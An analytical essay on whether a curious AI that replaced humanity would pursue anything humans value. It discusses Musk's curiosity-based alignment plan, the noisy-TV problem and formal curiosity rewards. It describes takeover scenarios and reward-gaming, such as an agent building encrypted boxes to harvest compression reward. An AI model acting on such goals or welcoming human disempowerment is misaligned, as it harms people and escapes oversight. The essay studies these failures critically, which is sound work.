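# Whether a curious AI successor's interests would seem interesting or valuable to humans

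## The hope placed in a curious successor

AI succession means that artificial intelligence replaces humanity in deciding what happens on Earth and, in time, beyond it. Humans might die out, or they might survive with about as much say over the future as chimpanzees have now.

Many people who think about AI replacing humanity regard it as a disaster to avoid. A few welcome it, and others hope that it would at least not be a total loss. One reason for that hope is that the AI might be a *curious successor*, meaning an AI, or a civilization of AIs, that takes over from humanity and seeks novelty or knowledge for its own sake. Such a successor would presumably explore, run experiments and prove theorems rather than cover the galaxy with copies of a single dull object. The future would then hold discovery and variety even with no humans around to enjoy them. But what would a curious successor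 be curious about, and would humans find any of it interesting or valuable?

### Musk's proposal

The best-known version of the hope comes from Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI in 2023. In a live audio talk that July, he said he planned to make xAI's models "maximally curious" and truth-seeking (Fortune, 2023). He argued that an AI trying only to understand the universe would side with people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity." Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, reports his supporting claim that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system put together are probably less interesting than humanity.

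Musk meant this as a replacement for writing moral rules into an AI, a preference that NBC San Diego also reported. The reason appears in a longer quotation in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023): anyone who programs morality has to ask whose morality. (Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, liked the sentiment but thought that the plan would fail, and that its success would be worse.)

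Musk has since kept the idea but added to it. In December 2025 he listed the most important things for AI as "truth and beauty and curiosity", according to Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025). On Moonshots, the podcast of the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, Musk said that truth keeps an AI from going insane, curiosity leads it to foster sentient life, and a sense of beauty makes for a great future. The addition of beauty suggests that curiosity alone would not lead to a great future.

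Musk gave the fullest statement of this hope in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expected human intelligence to shrink to less than 1% of the total and saw no way for people to stay in charge of something vastly smarter than they are, but he thought they could choose its values. He argued that a mind has to be curious and has to exist to understand the universe, so an AI with that mission would want intelligence to spread and last. Being curious, it would also want to know where humanity is heading, and it would keep humanity going because it could not find out otherwise.

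Patel was not persuaded and asked whether humans, even if they are more interesting than rocks, are more interesting than whatever else an AI could make out of the same atoms. Musk answered that scope matters as well as scale. Getting rid of humanity, he said, would add only a tiny number of robots, all identical, and lose everything there is to learn from people. Patel replied that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot, and the conversation moved on to who would be in control. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a critical commentary on the interview, also argues that if robots are dull because they are identical, the AI can make them different.

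In October 2026 Musk made the case again, to the biographer Walter Isaacson. According to 虎嗅网's edited Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he argued that a curious system would treat human civilization as a valuable specimen of evolution, and that a human society spread over several planets contains far more information than a dead universe. The system would probably watch people from a distance, much as people watch chimpanzees in a reserve. By December, in an interview that 虎嗅网 translated under the same heading, Musk was saying that humans might be only the "boot program" for digital superintelligence, the small piece of code that starts a computer and then hands over control. He still wanted to be on the human team, so the commentary on the Patel interview stops short of calling him a "successionist", the usual word for someone who welcomes the handover.

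This is a weak argument for human survival, for the reason Patel identified. Being more interesting than rocks is easy, but for curiosity to protect people, they would have to be more interesting than every other use of the matter and energy they take up. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that for almost any set of values, the most fascinating minds to study would not be human.

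But this objection slightly supports a different hope. If a curious AI would pass over humans because it could make or find something more interesting, the future would presumably be full of things more interesting than humans. Someone who cared about discovery and variety wherever they occurred might take comfort in that.

### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the comforting thought has four premises.

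1. A curious successor keeps seeking what is new to it and learnable.
2. What is new and learnable to it is varied and intricate.
3. Varied and intricate pursuits are ones that humans would find interesting.
4. A future full of such pursuits is valuable.

The hope is only that the future would be worth something because of what a curious successor does with it. This doesn't require any human to survive, and it has no bearing on how the successor would treat the humans it encountered.

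People who argue about curious AI mostly argue about whether it would like us. They take for granted the second premise, that curiosity, left to itself, goes to rich and complicated things. Human curiosity often does. But what counts as "new" and "learnable" depends on who is learning, and a mind unlike ours might find an endless supply of both in something that would bore us after five minutes. The "learnable" requirement rules out at least one such thing, a screen of random static, which is always new, but nobody can learn anything from it. A theory of curiosity by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes this requirement exact.

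A mind values something *finally* if it wants it for its own sake, and *instrumentally* if it wants it as a means to something else. People do crosswords, for example, so human curiosity is at least partly final. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares deny the first premise. They argue that a superintelligence would most likely investigate things only because, and only as far as, the answers were useful to it.

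Yudkowsky and Soares call the useful part of curiosity "value of information", an estimate of how much better a mind could act if it knew the answer to a question. They argue that a mind doesn't need to delight in discovery to investigate oddities, even when it can't make this estimate for a particular one, such as an odd patch of dirt that turns out to hide treasure. It can notice from past cases that odd patches sometimes hide something valuable, and adopt a policy of checking them whenever that takes little effort.

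The two kinds of curiosity can look the same from outside for a while. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake but cannot work out in advance which cheesecake is best. With a billion galaxies at its disposal, it might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe once. To an onlooker, it would seem to love novelty. But when the expected gain from another recipe drops to almost nothing, it turns all the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it found and eats that until the end of time.

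If they are right about what superintelligences will be like, the hope fails at once. But we can grant, for the sake of argument, the first premise that the successor's curiosity is final and does not stop when the answers stop being useful. That rules out the cheesecake ending, at least in that form, and the hope then depends on what such a curiosity would pursue.

### What "interesting" can mean

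The argument also relies on an ambiguous word, "interesting". Calling something interesting can mean that it holds somebody's attention, or that it deserves attention whether or not it gets any. People easily move from the second meaning to the further claim that the world is better for having the thing in it.

Lightning shows that what holds people's attention, what deserves it, and what makes the world better can all differ. For a very long time people explained lightning by saying that Thor was angry, and the story still holds an audience. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the real explanation has far more practical value, but its dense mathematics often bores students. As an account of lightning, the physics deserves the attention that the myth gets. A bolt that kills a farmer makes the world worse, even if the storm was gripping and a physicist could learn a lot from it.

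Musk has offered a larger example of something that would be interesting without being good. Hetzner (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* that in July 2025 Musk thought AI would most likely turn out well for mankind, and wanted to be around to see it even if it did not. These views are consistent, since plenty of people would watch a catastrophe they would try hard to prevent. Shin, writing about the 2023 proposal, thought of the short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a computer finds humans interesting but wipes out all except five of them, whom it tortures forever for entertainment or perhaps revenge.

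Separating the meanings makes the gaps in the argument easier to see. The first premise is about what holds the successor's attention, the third is about what holds human attention or what humans judge to deserve it, and the fourth is about what makes a future good. However much attention something gets, from anyone, it takes a further argument to show that it makes a future good. The gaps might also help the optimist. Humans could be bored by something that deserves attention, as the students are by the physics of lightning, so a successor whose pursuits bored us would not necessarily have wasted the universe.

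### Bits, and three strings of digits

"Varied and intricate" is vague, and so is the claim that humanity contains more information than a dead universe. Mathematicians have exact measures of information, but the most common ones give different results in some very simple cases. Here are three strings of 32 binary digits.

- A repeated pattern: `01010101 01010101 01010101 01010101`
- Coin flips, with heads as 1: `10110001 01110100 11000010 11110010`
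- Pi, the first 32 binary digits after the point: `00100100 00111111 01101010 10001000`

A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory in 1948, extended this to outcomes of any probability, so that an outcome with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. One toss of a fair coin therefore carries one bit. If a bent coin lands heads nine times out of ten, a head carries only about 0.15 bits, because it was likely, while a tail carries about 3.3. The average is about 0.47 bits per toss.

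The amount of Shannon information in the three strings depends on what the observer expected. Someone convinced that all three came from a fair coin must give each the same probability, 1 in 2³², and so gets 32 bits from each, including the repeated pattern. This sounds wrong because nobody would still believe in the coin after a dozen perfect alternations. An observer who has noticed the pattern can predict each further digit almost with certainty, and so gets almost no information from it. Shannon's measure requires an observer, or at least a set of probabilities, so it is undefined for a string, a planet or a civilization taken by itself.

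In 1965, the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a measure that does not depend on the observer. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string. That amount could exceed the complexity of a 32-digit string, so each string is better imagined as continuing to a million digits.

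The pattern then has a very short program, which writes "01" half a million times. Mathematicians have known for centuries how to calculate pi to any accuracy, and a program that does so and stops after a million digits also takes only a few lines. The coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the string itself, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 20 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits. By Kolmogorov's measure, pi is therefore close to the boring pattern and far from the coin flips.

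The digits of pi do not look orderly, and to a *bounded observer*, one with limited computing time, they may never look orderly. In binary, zeros and ones turn up about equally often, and so do all the possible pairs and triples. Such tests on trillions of digits have found no clear departure from chance. All the order in pi is in the procedure that generates it, and counting digits does not reveal it.

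An observer who suspects that the string comes from pi can calculate pi and compare. But that takes a guess about which program to try, and guessing is harder if the string starts at an unknown position far into pi's digits or comes from a formula nobody has thought of. Without a guess, the observer has to search through possible programs. There are about 10³⁰ programs that are 100 bits long, which is roughly a dozen characters of text. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years to try them all, even if each one finished instantly. Some never finish, and no general method can identify all of those beforehand, which is why no algorithm can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Finding a short program shows that the string is simple, but if the search finds none, the string may be random or the observer may not have searched long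 enough.

Every physical mind can do only a limited amount of computation, and this would be true of a superintelligence too, though its limit would be much higher. Such a mind can know exactly what pi is and still not know its ten-trillionth digit. Although the digit follows from what the mind already knows, calculating it would still give the mind new information.

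## Curiosity as surprise, and its capture by random noise

The simplest way to make a machine curious is to reward it for *surprise*, which is how improbable an observation was under the machine's model. If the model gave the observation probability *p*, the surprise in bits is Shannon's log₂(1/*p*). Researchers also call it prediction error. An agent that seeks surprise goes wherever its predictions are worst.

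Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tried this on 54 video games and simulations. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favors the ones that bring reward. The agents got nothing for scoring points or winning. Their only reward at each step was

*r* = −log *p*(φ(*x*′) | *x*, *a*)

Here *x* is what the agent sees, *a* is the action it takes, *x*′ is what it sees next, and φ reduces an image to a shorter list of numbers.

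This worked better than one might expect. In Super Mario Bros. the agent found 11 levels, including secret rooms. In 75% of the Atari games, the better of two versions outscored an agent that acted at random. Dying sent an agent back to the start of a game, which it could already predict, so it learned to stay alive. When two curious agents played each other at Pong, their rallies grew long enough to break the software running the game.

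This gives some hope that curiosity leads to rich and complicated things, but the result may depend on how games are designed. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at leading a player from one new thing to the next, so an agent that seeks novelty in a game ends up roughly where the designers wanted it. The rest of the universe wasn't designed that way, so curiosity may not lead to similar results there.

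### Why static never gets boring

Suppose an agent can either walk along a corridor or watch a television that jumps at random among 1,024 pictures. At first it can predict neither. With practice it learns to give 99.9% probability to the correct view of the corridor at each step, and its surprise there drops to about 0.001 bits. It also learns that the 1,024 pictures are equally likely. Its model of the television is then perfect, but every new picture still brings log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of surprise.

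Burda and colleagues state the general rule that, under a perfect model, the expected reward equals the *entropy* of whatever comes next, which is its average surprise. Entropy is a property of the source, so learning cannot lower it. An agent that maximizes surprise over a long life will therefore keep watching the source with the highest entropy it can find. Static has far more entropy than the 1,024 pictures, since a screen of 100 by 100 dots, each black or white with equal chance, gives 10,000 bits per frame.

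Greater intelligence would not solve this problem. If an agent values surprise as an end in itself, it could understand static completely and still prefer to watch it, without making a mistake. People are drawn to randomness too, as the popularity of casinos shows. Lack of intelligence makes the problem worse, because anything an agent can't learn, whether because its learning algorithm is weak or because it sees only part of its surroundings, affects it the same way noise does.

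Another simple approach is to reward the agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in. The agent keeps a *visit count* for each situation and gets a bonus that shrinks as the count grows, for example one divided by the count's square root. This does stop the agent from getting stuck on the 1,024 pictures. After a million looks, it has seen each picture nearly a thousand times, and the bonus has shrunk to about 3% of its original size. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), counting reliably avoids such traps in small grid worlds, but is not feasible in many environments with a large number of distinct situations.

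Static is the extreme case. The screen of 10,000 dots has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible frames, so in practice no frame ever repeats and the agent collects the full bonus every time. It could avoid this by counting similar frames as the same. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out that when there are more possible objects than an agent can ever meet, a measure of rarity depends completely on how the agent groups them. An agent that groups all static together gets bored within seconds, but the rule "seek what is rare" doesn't specify that grouping.

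### The noisy television, built

Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction error in 1991, and that same year he identified the trouble with randomness and suggested a remedy. Researchers came to call this problem the *noisy TV problem*. For a long time it was mostly a thought experiment, but Burda and colleagues tested it by putting a TV in an agent's simulated environment.

The researchers started with a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent began in the room farthest from the goal and could step forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. Agents that also got a bonus for surprise typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a television to the maze, and an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although with enough training the agents sometimes learned to reach the goal consistently.

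Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, describe this result as an agent that switches channels forever instead of moving, which overstates what Burda and colleagues reported. Savinov and colleagues' own experiments came closer to that description, although nobody had added a distraction on purpose. They put agents into randomly generated 3D mazes where the standard set of actions happened to include firing a gun. The surprise-seeking agent learned to shoot until it ran out of ammunition.

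Savinov and colleagues also removed all outside reward and measured roughly how much of the maze each agent covered, averaging over 30 training runs. An agent with no curiosity scored 191, while the surprise-seeker scored 72. The surprise-seeker's coverage rose early in training, then declined as it got better at finding surprise. Taking away the gun hardly helped, as the agent with no curiosity then scored 217 and the surprise-seeker 87. The researchers guessed from the videos that the surprise-seeker was getting stuck close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view the most.

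These results are worse for the hope than the television example is. An agent designed to explore saw less of its world than one with no interest in it, because ordinary wallpaper, seen up close, was surprising enough to hold its attention.

Savinov and colleagues proposed to fix this by rewarding an observation only if it takes more than a few steps to reach from anything the agent remembers. The view after a gunshot is one step from the view before it, so it gets no reward. This raised coverage to 475, compared with 796 for an agent that could read its own coordinates and got a reward for every new patch of floor. But the reward measures the effort of reaching an observation rather than what the agent learns from it, so a distant room gets the bonus even if it is empty.

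### What noise-robust methods achieve

Another early remedy, *random network distillation*, has the agent pass each image through a fixed neural network with random settings and try to predict the output. The image fully determines the output, so in principle the agent can learn to predict it perfectly. But static keeps producing new images. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a test in which the agent carried the television through a maze and could watch it at any time. The agent still got its highest curiosity rewards from the television, as did an improved version, though to a lesser degree. Only the improved version did better than an agent with no curiosity, and only moderately.

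More recent methods reward improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) uses one neural network to predict what the agent will see next, and a second to predict how large the first network's error would have been before its latest round of training. The reward is this expected old error minus the actual new one. When the agent learns its way around a corridor, the error falls and the agent earns a reward. Static is as unpredictable after training as before, so the reward is about zero. Hou and colleagues tested this with added noise on image-prediction tasks, a 3D maze and Atari games. Compared with rival methods, the reward settled faster, and the agent explored more of the maze and scored higher on Atari.

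They nevertheless call robust exploration around noisy televisions an open problem. They write that most existing methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or massive amounts of data to filter out the noise, and that noise dominates exploration until then. Herrmann and Schmidhuber identify a related weakness that remained in 2026. Measures of what an agent has learned can score an object only after the agent has put effort into learning from it, but a useful measure of interestingness has to guide that effort in advance.

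This matters a great deal for engineers with a limited training budget, but much less for a successor with billions of years, which could sample every source of static in the galaxy once and move on. For the successor, it matters more whether its curiosity gives it any reason to move on, which depends on what it rewards itself for.

### Surprise without learning

*Information gain* is how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs about how its world works, measured in bits. The observer starts with several hypotheses and a probability for each. After the observation it updates them by Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to how well it predicted what happened. The gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs from the old:

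gain = Σ new(*h*) × log₂ [new(*h*) / old(*h*)]

The sum is over all hypotheses *h*. If the beliefs do not change, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the gain is 0.

Learning something in this sense can make an observer less certain. Suppose it was 99% sure of one theory, and an experiment leaves it split evenly between that theory and a rival. Its beliefs have moved a long way, and the formula gives 2.3 bits.

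Surprise and information gain can differ greatly, as when an observer watches flips of a fair coin without knowing it is fair. The observer starts out considering every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" equally likely, and updates after each flip. The table gives the totals, assuming that half the flips come up heads (except for the single flip, where the result makes no difference).

| Flips | Total surprise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
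|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 11.4 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 1,004.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,009.6 | 8.9 |

Someone who knew from the start that the coin was fair would get exactly 1,000 bits of surprise from 1,000 flips. Not knowing the bias adds fewer than 5 bits. So nearly all the surprise comes from the coin's randomness, and an observer who started out not knowing the bias learns only about 4 bits about it.

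The information gain also shrinks as the flips continue. After *n* flips, the observer has narrowed the bias to a range whose width is proportional to 1/√*n*. Halving that range takes four times as many flips and yields one bit. The total gain therefore grows like half the logarithm of *n*, and one more flip adds about 0.72/*n* bits on average. By the thousandth flip this is less than a thousandth of a bit, while the surprise is still a full bit per flip. An agent that seeks information gain will soon switch from this coin to something that offers more, even though the gain never reaches exactly zero.

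### Knowledge-seeking agents

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), the computer scientist Laurent Orseau describes an agent driven entirely by curiosity. It has no teacher or task, and its goal is to explore its world completely and optimally. The agent is an idealization with unlimited computing power. It considers every world that a computer program could generate, gives shorter programs more initial weight, and picks the actions it expects to rule out the most weight.

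This first agent was really a surprise-seeker, which made sense because Orseau assumed a deterministic world, where each hypothesis either predicts exactly what happens or is wrong. Suppose an observation rules out all hypotheses except some with a combined weight of one eighth. The agent had given that observation a probability of one eighth, so the surprise is 3 bits. Each surviving hypothesis is now eight times as probable as before, so the information gain is also 3 bits. The two measures always agree in a deterministic world, so seeking surprise is a good way to learn there.

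The two agents behave differently when faced with real randomness, as they do with the coin. Orseau admitted to Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that the first agent might mistake noise for information, get addicted to it and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever." He added that one could well call this self-delusion. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts such an agent from working out which world it is in.

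The fix was to reward information gain directly and to let the agent's hypotheses include chance. In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) show that the resulting agent does not treat noise as information. It also avoids traps it could never escape, and learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. Orseau also expected it to be less single-minded, sometimes leaving a source of information to look at the rest of the world before returning.

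*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with demonstrations that run in a web browser, puts simplified versions of both kinds of agent in a 10-by-10 grid. One square, next to the starting point, gives off random signals. The surprise-seekers stopped exploring and watched the noise constantly. The agent that sought information gain ignored it and explored normally.

A second experiment in *AIXIjs* shows what such an agent does when it has nothing left to learn. A dispenser somewhere in the grid gave out a reward three quarters of the time. In one version, the agent's hypotheses differed only about where the dispenser was. Once the agent found it, no action could change its beliefs, so no action had any value to it and it wandered at random. After 200 steps, it had seen 77% of the grid on average. In the other version, the agent had separate beliefs about each square. It learned little about the other squares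 from finding the dispenser, so it kept exploring and saw almost 99% of the grid.

A successor in the first agent's position would have no reason to prefer a garden to a rubbish heap. Even if it valued learning for its own sake, that would not help if it ran out of questions to answer. It might never run out completely. *AIXIjs* points out that an agent with a broad enough set of hypotheses always has some that it cannot refute, such as the idea that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. But a civilization that kept checking the color of emeralds would not be the future full of discovery that people had in mind.

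### Why a knowledge-seeker does not fool itself

An agent that can control its own senses can feed itself whatever it likes to see, which is easier than exploring. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this with an imaginary "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent's senses that the agent can program to replace its observations with anything it chooses.

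They compare four idealized agents. One that seeks reward would set the box to always show the maximum reward. One that seeks a goal would have the box show the goal as reached, if that was quicker than reaching it. One that wants to predict correctly would make the box produce something monotonous. Only the knowledge-seeker would not use the box consistently, because it wrote the box's program and so already knows what the box will show. To learn more, it has to look at the world outside.

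This is an advantage of curiosity over most other goals, and it removes one way a curious successor might end up with an empty future, which is by retreating into inputs it generates for itself. Ring and Orseau offer their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems. They argue directly only about an agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. The argument also relies on unlimited computing power, since an agent with limited computing power can write a short program without knowing what it will output. And the knowledge-seeker in their paper is the early, surprise-seeking kind, which would not generate its own noise but could still be captured by noise from another source.

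### Fingerprints

Scott Alexander's objection to Musk's plan in Astral Codex Ten is not limited to random noise. He points out that the complex part of humans might not be the part we care about. He would like to think that humans are objectively more interesting than moon rocks, because they are harder to predict and capable of more complex behavior. But the most complex and unpredictable thing about people could turn out to be how their fingerprints form, while their food culture is a dull consequence of a few taste receptors. He asks whether the AI would then grow a trillion human fingers in vats and leave people with only nutrient sludge to eat.

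Alexander would not be surprised if most formal definitions of curiosity had some *superstimulus* that humans would find very boring. In biology, a superstimulus is an exaggerated imitation that triggers an instinct more strongly than the real thing, as when a bird prefers to sit on an oversized fake egg. Alexander's example is an AI that replaces humans with random noise because noise is more complex, though he calls this "a kind of exaggerated scenario".

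He is right about surprise and visit counts, and for both the superstimulus is random static. He also imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system and destroys the solar system so that it can be certain it knows everything about what is left. An agent that values information gain avoids both problems. Live static doesn't change its beliefs, and an empty solar system has nothing for it to learn. Orseau makes the same point about an agent that jumps into a trap where all its observations are the same. The agent can then predict perfectly, but a knowledge-seeker would place no value on that.

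Fingerprints are a harder case. Even identical twins have different ones, so chance plays a part in how the ridges form, but once formed they last for life. A fingerprint is therefore a bit like a recording of static. Watching live static teaches you nothing about the world, because each frame is independent of the last. But suppose an agent has beliefs about the contents of a disk, which holds a billion recorded coin flips it has never seen. Each digit it reads rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so it gains a full bit, the most that any yes-or-no observation can provide on average. A human would find the recording just as dull as the live static.

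So whether information gain keeps the successor from studying fingers endlessly depends on which questions it has beliefs about. If its hypotheses concern only how fingerprints form in general, the trillionth finger, like the trillionth flip of the coin, adds almost no information. If it also has beliefs about each particular finger, every new finger is a new source of information, and if it can grow more fingers, it need never run out.

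Narrowing the hypotheses to general laws has a drawback, which the two versions of the grid experiment illustrate on a small scale. The agent with a single question lost interest in its world once it had the answer, while the agent with a question about every square kept exploring until it had seen nearly all the squares, whether or not they contained anything. Information gain resolves the part of Alexander's objection about pure noise but not the part about fingerprints, because the formula gives a bit about a finger the same value as a bit about a law of nature.

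## Curiosity as compression progress, and the encrypted box

To solve the fingerprint problem, a measure of curiosity would have to score a law of nature higher than a record of someone's fingerprint. Schmidhuber's theory does this by rewarding *compression progress*, the number of bits an observer saves in describing its past data after learning a new regularity.

An agent that seeks information gain can earn a bit for every digit it reads from the disk with a billion recorded coin flips. An agent that seeks compression progress earns almost nothing, because the flips take a billion bits to store no matter how long it studies them. Fingerprints are nearly as unrewarding for the second agent. It can save some bits by learning how ridges usually run, but it has to store the random details of each print in full, so once it understands ridges, another trillion prints bring it no more reward.

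### Schmidhuber's theory

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it has ever observed and keeps looking for shorter ways to encode it. Its reward at each step is

*r* = *C*(old compressor, history) − *C*(new compressor, history)

Here *C* is the number of bits needed to encode the history, including the length of the compressor. Both terms use the same history, which includes the latest observation, because otherwise an agent could earn a reward just by moving on to easier data.

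A compressor here is any program that can reproduce the data exactly. An observer that predicts well can also compress well, because it has to store only its mistakes. Someone who films falling apples must at first record where each apple is in every frame. Newton's law of gravity gives most of those positions from a short formula, so both old and new recordings shrink. General relativity then shortened the record again by explaining many of the small errors in Newton's predictions. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving of this kind a discovery.

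An agent gets bored when it can't find a shorter description of what it sees. This happens in a dark room, where it can soon predict everything, and in front of static, which it can never predict.

Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives the example of a world with red and blue boxes. Every red box contains a new, easily learned geometric pattern, and every blue box contains a white noise generator. An agent that seeks surprise would find a blue box and stay there. An agent that seeks compression progress is rewarded for opening each red box but not the blue ones, so it learns the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box. This policy works even though the agent has never seen the pattern inside.

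Schmidhuber thinks the same drive explains much of science, art, music and humor. People want to hear a song that is unfamiliar but has a pattern they can pick up quickly, not one they have just heard ten times or one so strange that it sounds like noise. Schoenberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop, presumably because its structure is harder to hear, and people who have studied it tend to like it more. A joke combines familiar ideas in a new way, so the listener can describe the combination more briefly than the separate parts. Artists do much the same thing, and scientists differ mainly in that they can write down the regularity they found. Schmidhuber also reports that, while learning to juggle in front of a mirror, he noticed an idiotic grin on his face whenever he made progress.

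The theory separates beauty from interest. Among comparable things, the one an observer can describe most briefly is the most beautiful to that observer. But a thing is interesting only while the observer is still finding shorter descriptions of it, so a beautiful face can become boring.

Compression progress is a much better theory of curiosity than surprise-seeking. It explains why people get bored by both what is too simple and what is too random, and it lets an agent's interests change as the agent learns. Schmidhuber contrasts this with EURISKO, a discovery program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, whose hand-written measure of interest became less and less suitable as the program invented new concepts. A successor with Schmidhuber's drive would presumably do science, write music and tell jokes, which is close to what the optimists want.

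### The encrypted box

Schmidhuber presented the idea at the Singularity Summit in 2009. By Yudkowsky's account, Schmidhuber proposed compression gain as the best and most moral goal to give an AI, and expected it to lead to science and art. In the question period, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would instead build devices that encrypt regular strings of ones and zeros with a secret key and then reveal the key, because that would yield more compression gain.

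Encryption scrambles data with a *key*, a string of random digits. The output of a good cipher is easy to unscramble with the key but looks like coin flips without it. If a box encrypts a long run of zeros, its output is therefore *pseudorandom data*, which comes from a short program but looks random to any observer with limited computing power and no key.

Suppose a box uses a cipher with a 256-bit key to produce one terabyte of data (8 trillion bits) and shows it to the agent. The agent finds no pattern and has to store every bit. Then the box reveals the key. Now the agent can encode the terabyte as the key plus a program that runs the cipher on zeros, which together might take 50,000 bits.

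| | Bits with the old compressor | Bits with the new compressor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First box | 8,000,000,000,256 | 50,256 | 7,999,999,950,000 |
| Second box | 8,000,000,000,256 | 256 | 8,000,000,000,000 |

(The extra 256 bits are the key, which is part of the history in both columns.) The second box has a new random key, so the first key doesn't help and the new terabyte again looks like noise. The agent already has the program, so the second box is worth slightly more than the first. Each later box is worth the same as the second, for as long as the agent has material to build boxes.

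For comparison, Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store the sensations of a lifetime, about 3 billion seconds, at roughly 100,000 bits per second, or 300 trillion bits in total. With 38 boxes, an agent would earn more reward than a person could by compressing all of those sensations to nothing.

There are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10⁴¹ times the age of the universe to try them all. A superintelligence might find a flaw in the cipher, but it could then switch to a stronger one, since it only needs a cipher that it cannot break itself. Nobody has proved that such ciphers exist, although modern cryptography depends on them.

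The box is also close to the best that any agent could do under Schmidhuber's formula. Each new observation first makes the agent's record longer, and learning then makes the record shorter. If we add up all the rewards over the agent's life, most of the terms cancel, which leaves

total reward = bits each observation cost on arrival − bits the whole history costs at the end

plus the length of the compressor the agent started with. To make this large, the agent needs data that look completely random when they arrive and completely simple in hindsight. Storing a raw bit never has to cost more than about one bit, so no terabyte can bring in much more than 8 trillion bits of reward. The encrypted box gets within a few hundred bits of that limit. Astronomy can't compete, because most of what a telescope records is either predictable already or noise that stays noise.

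If the box revealed the key before the digits, the agent could predict every digit and would earn no reward. For the same reason, the formula encourages an agent to put off understanding things. When the agent discovers gravity, it earns reward for compressing the films of falling apples it already has, but films it makes afterward are compressed from the start and earn nothing. An agent that suspected there was a law of gravity would therefore earn more by filming as many apples as it could before working the law out.

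Looks (2010) gives a similar thought experiment in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* and credits it to Steve Rayhawk. A generator stretches a secret seed of *n* bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits, and the agent then looks up the seed. Each extra bit in the seed doubles the reward. Rayhawk's point was that not everything interesting by this definition is interesting to humans, and Looks adds that this kind of progress would be "very uninteresting to most people."

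### Does the builder already know the trick?

An agent that built the box knows how the box works, so it may seem to have nothing left to learn. Ring and Orseau made a similar argument about the knowledge-seeker and its delusion box.

But the agent needs the key to compress the encrypted box's output, even if it knows how the box works. The agent can have the box draw the key from a physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay, without revealing it. Knowing how the box works even helps a little, as the second row of the table shows, because the agent no longer has to use bits to describe the cipher program.

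It also makes no difference that the agent can foresee its progress, since Schmidhuber's agent opens the next red box precisely because it expects to learn something from it. Under the theory, an encrypted box is a red box. The formula doesn't require the patterns inside red boxes to be varied or pretty, though we imagine them that way when we read about them.

Changing the formula to reward only progress beyond what the agent expected would remove the appeal of the boxes, but also of everything else. An agent can't expect to exceed its own expectations, so it would expect no reward from any action.

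### Is it only self-stimulation?

A more sympathetic reply is that understanding is valuable, and the box reveals a flaw in the agent rather than in the idea. On this view, the agent is like a rat that keeps pressing a lever wired to the pleasure center of its brain. The rat's behavior doesn't show that food and company are worthless.

The comparison is imperfect, because the lever bypasses everything that pleasure normally depends on, whereas the agent with the box doesn't tamper with its reward signal or its senses. The data and the key are real, and the description really does get shorter. People do something similar for fun when one person sets a crossword and another solves it, or when a novelist hides the murderer's identity until the last chapter.

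A rule that the agent gets no reward for data it produced itself would exclude the box, but it would also exclude too much else. Physicists build particle colliders to produce data that would not otherwise exist, and composers write music. Schmidhuber attributes both to the drive. AIs in a civilization could also easily get around the rule by building boxes for one another.

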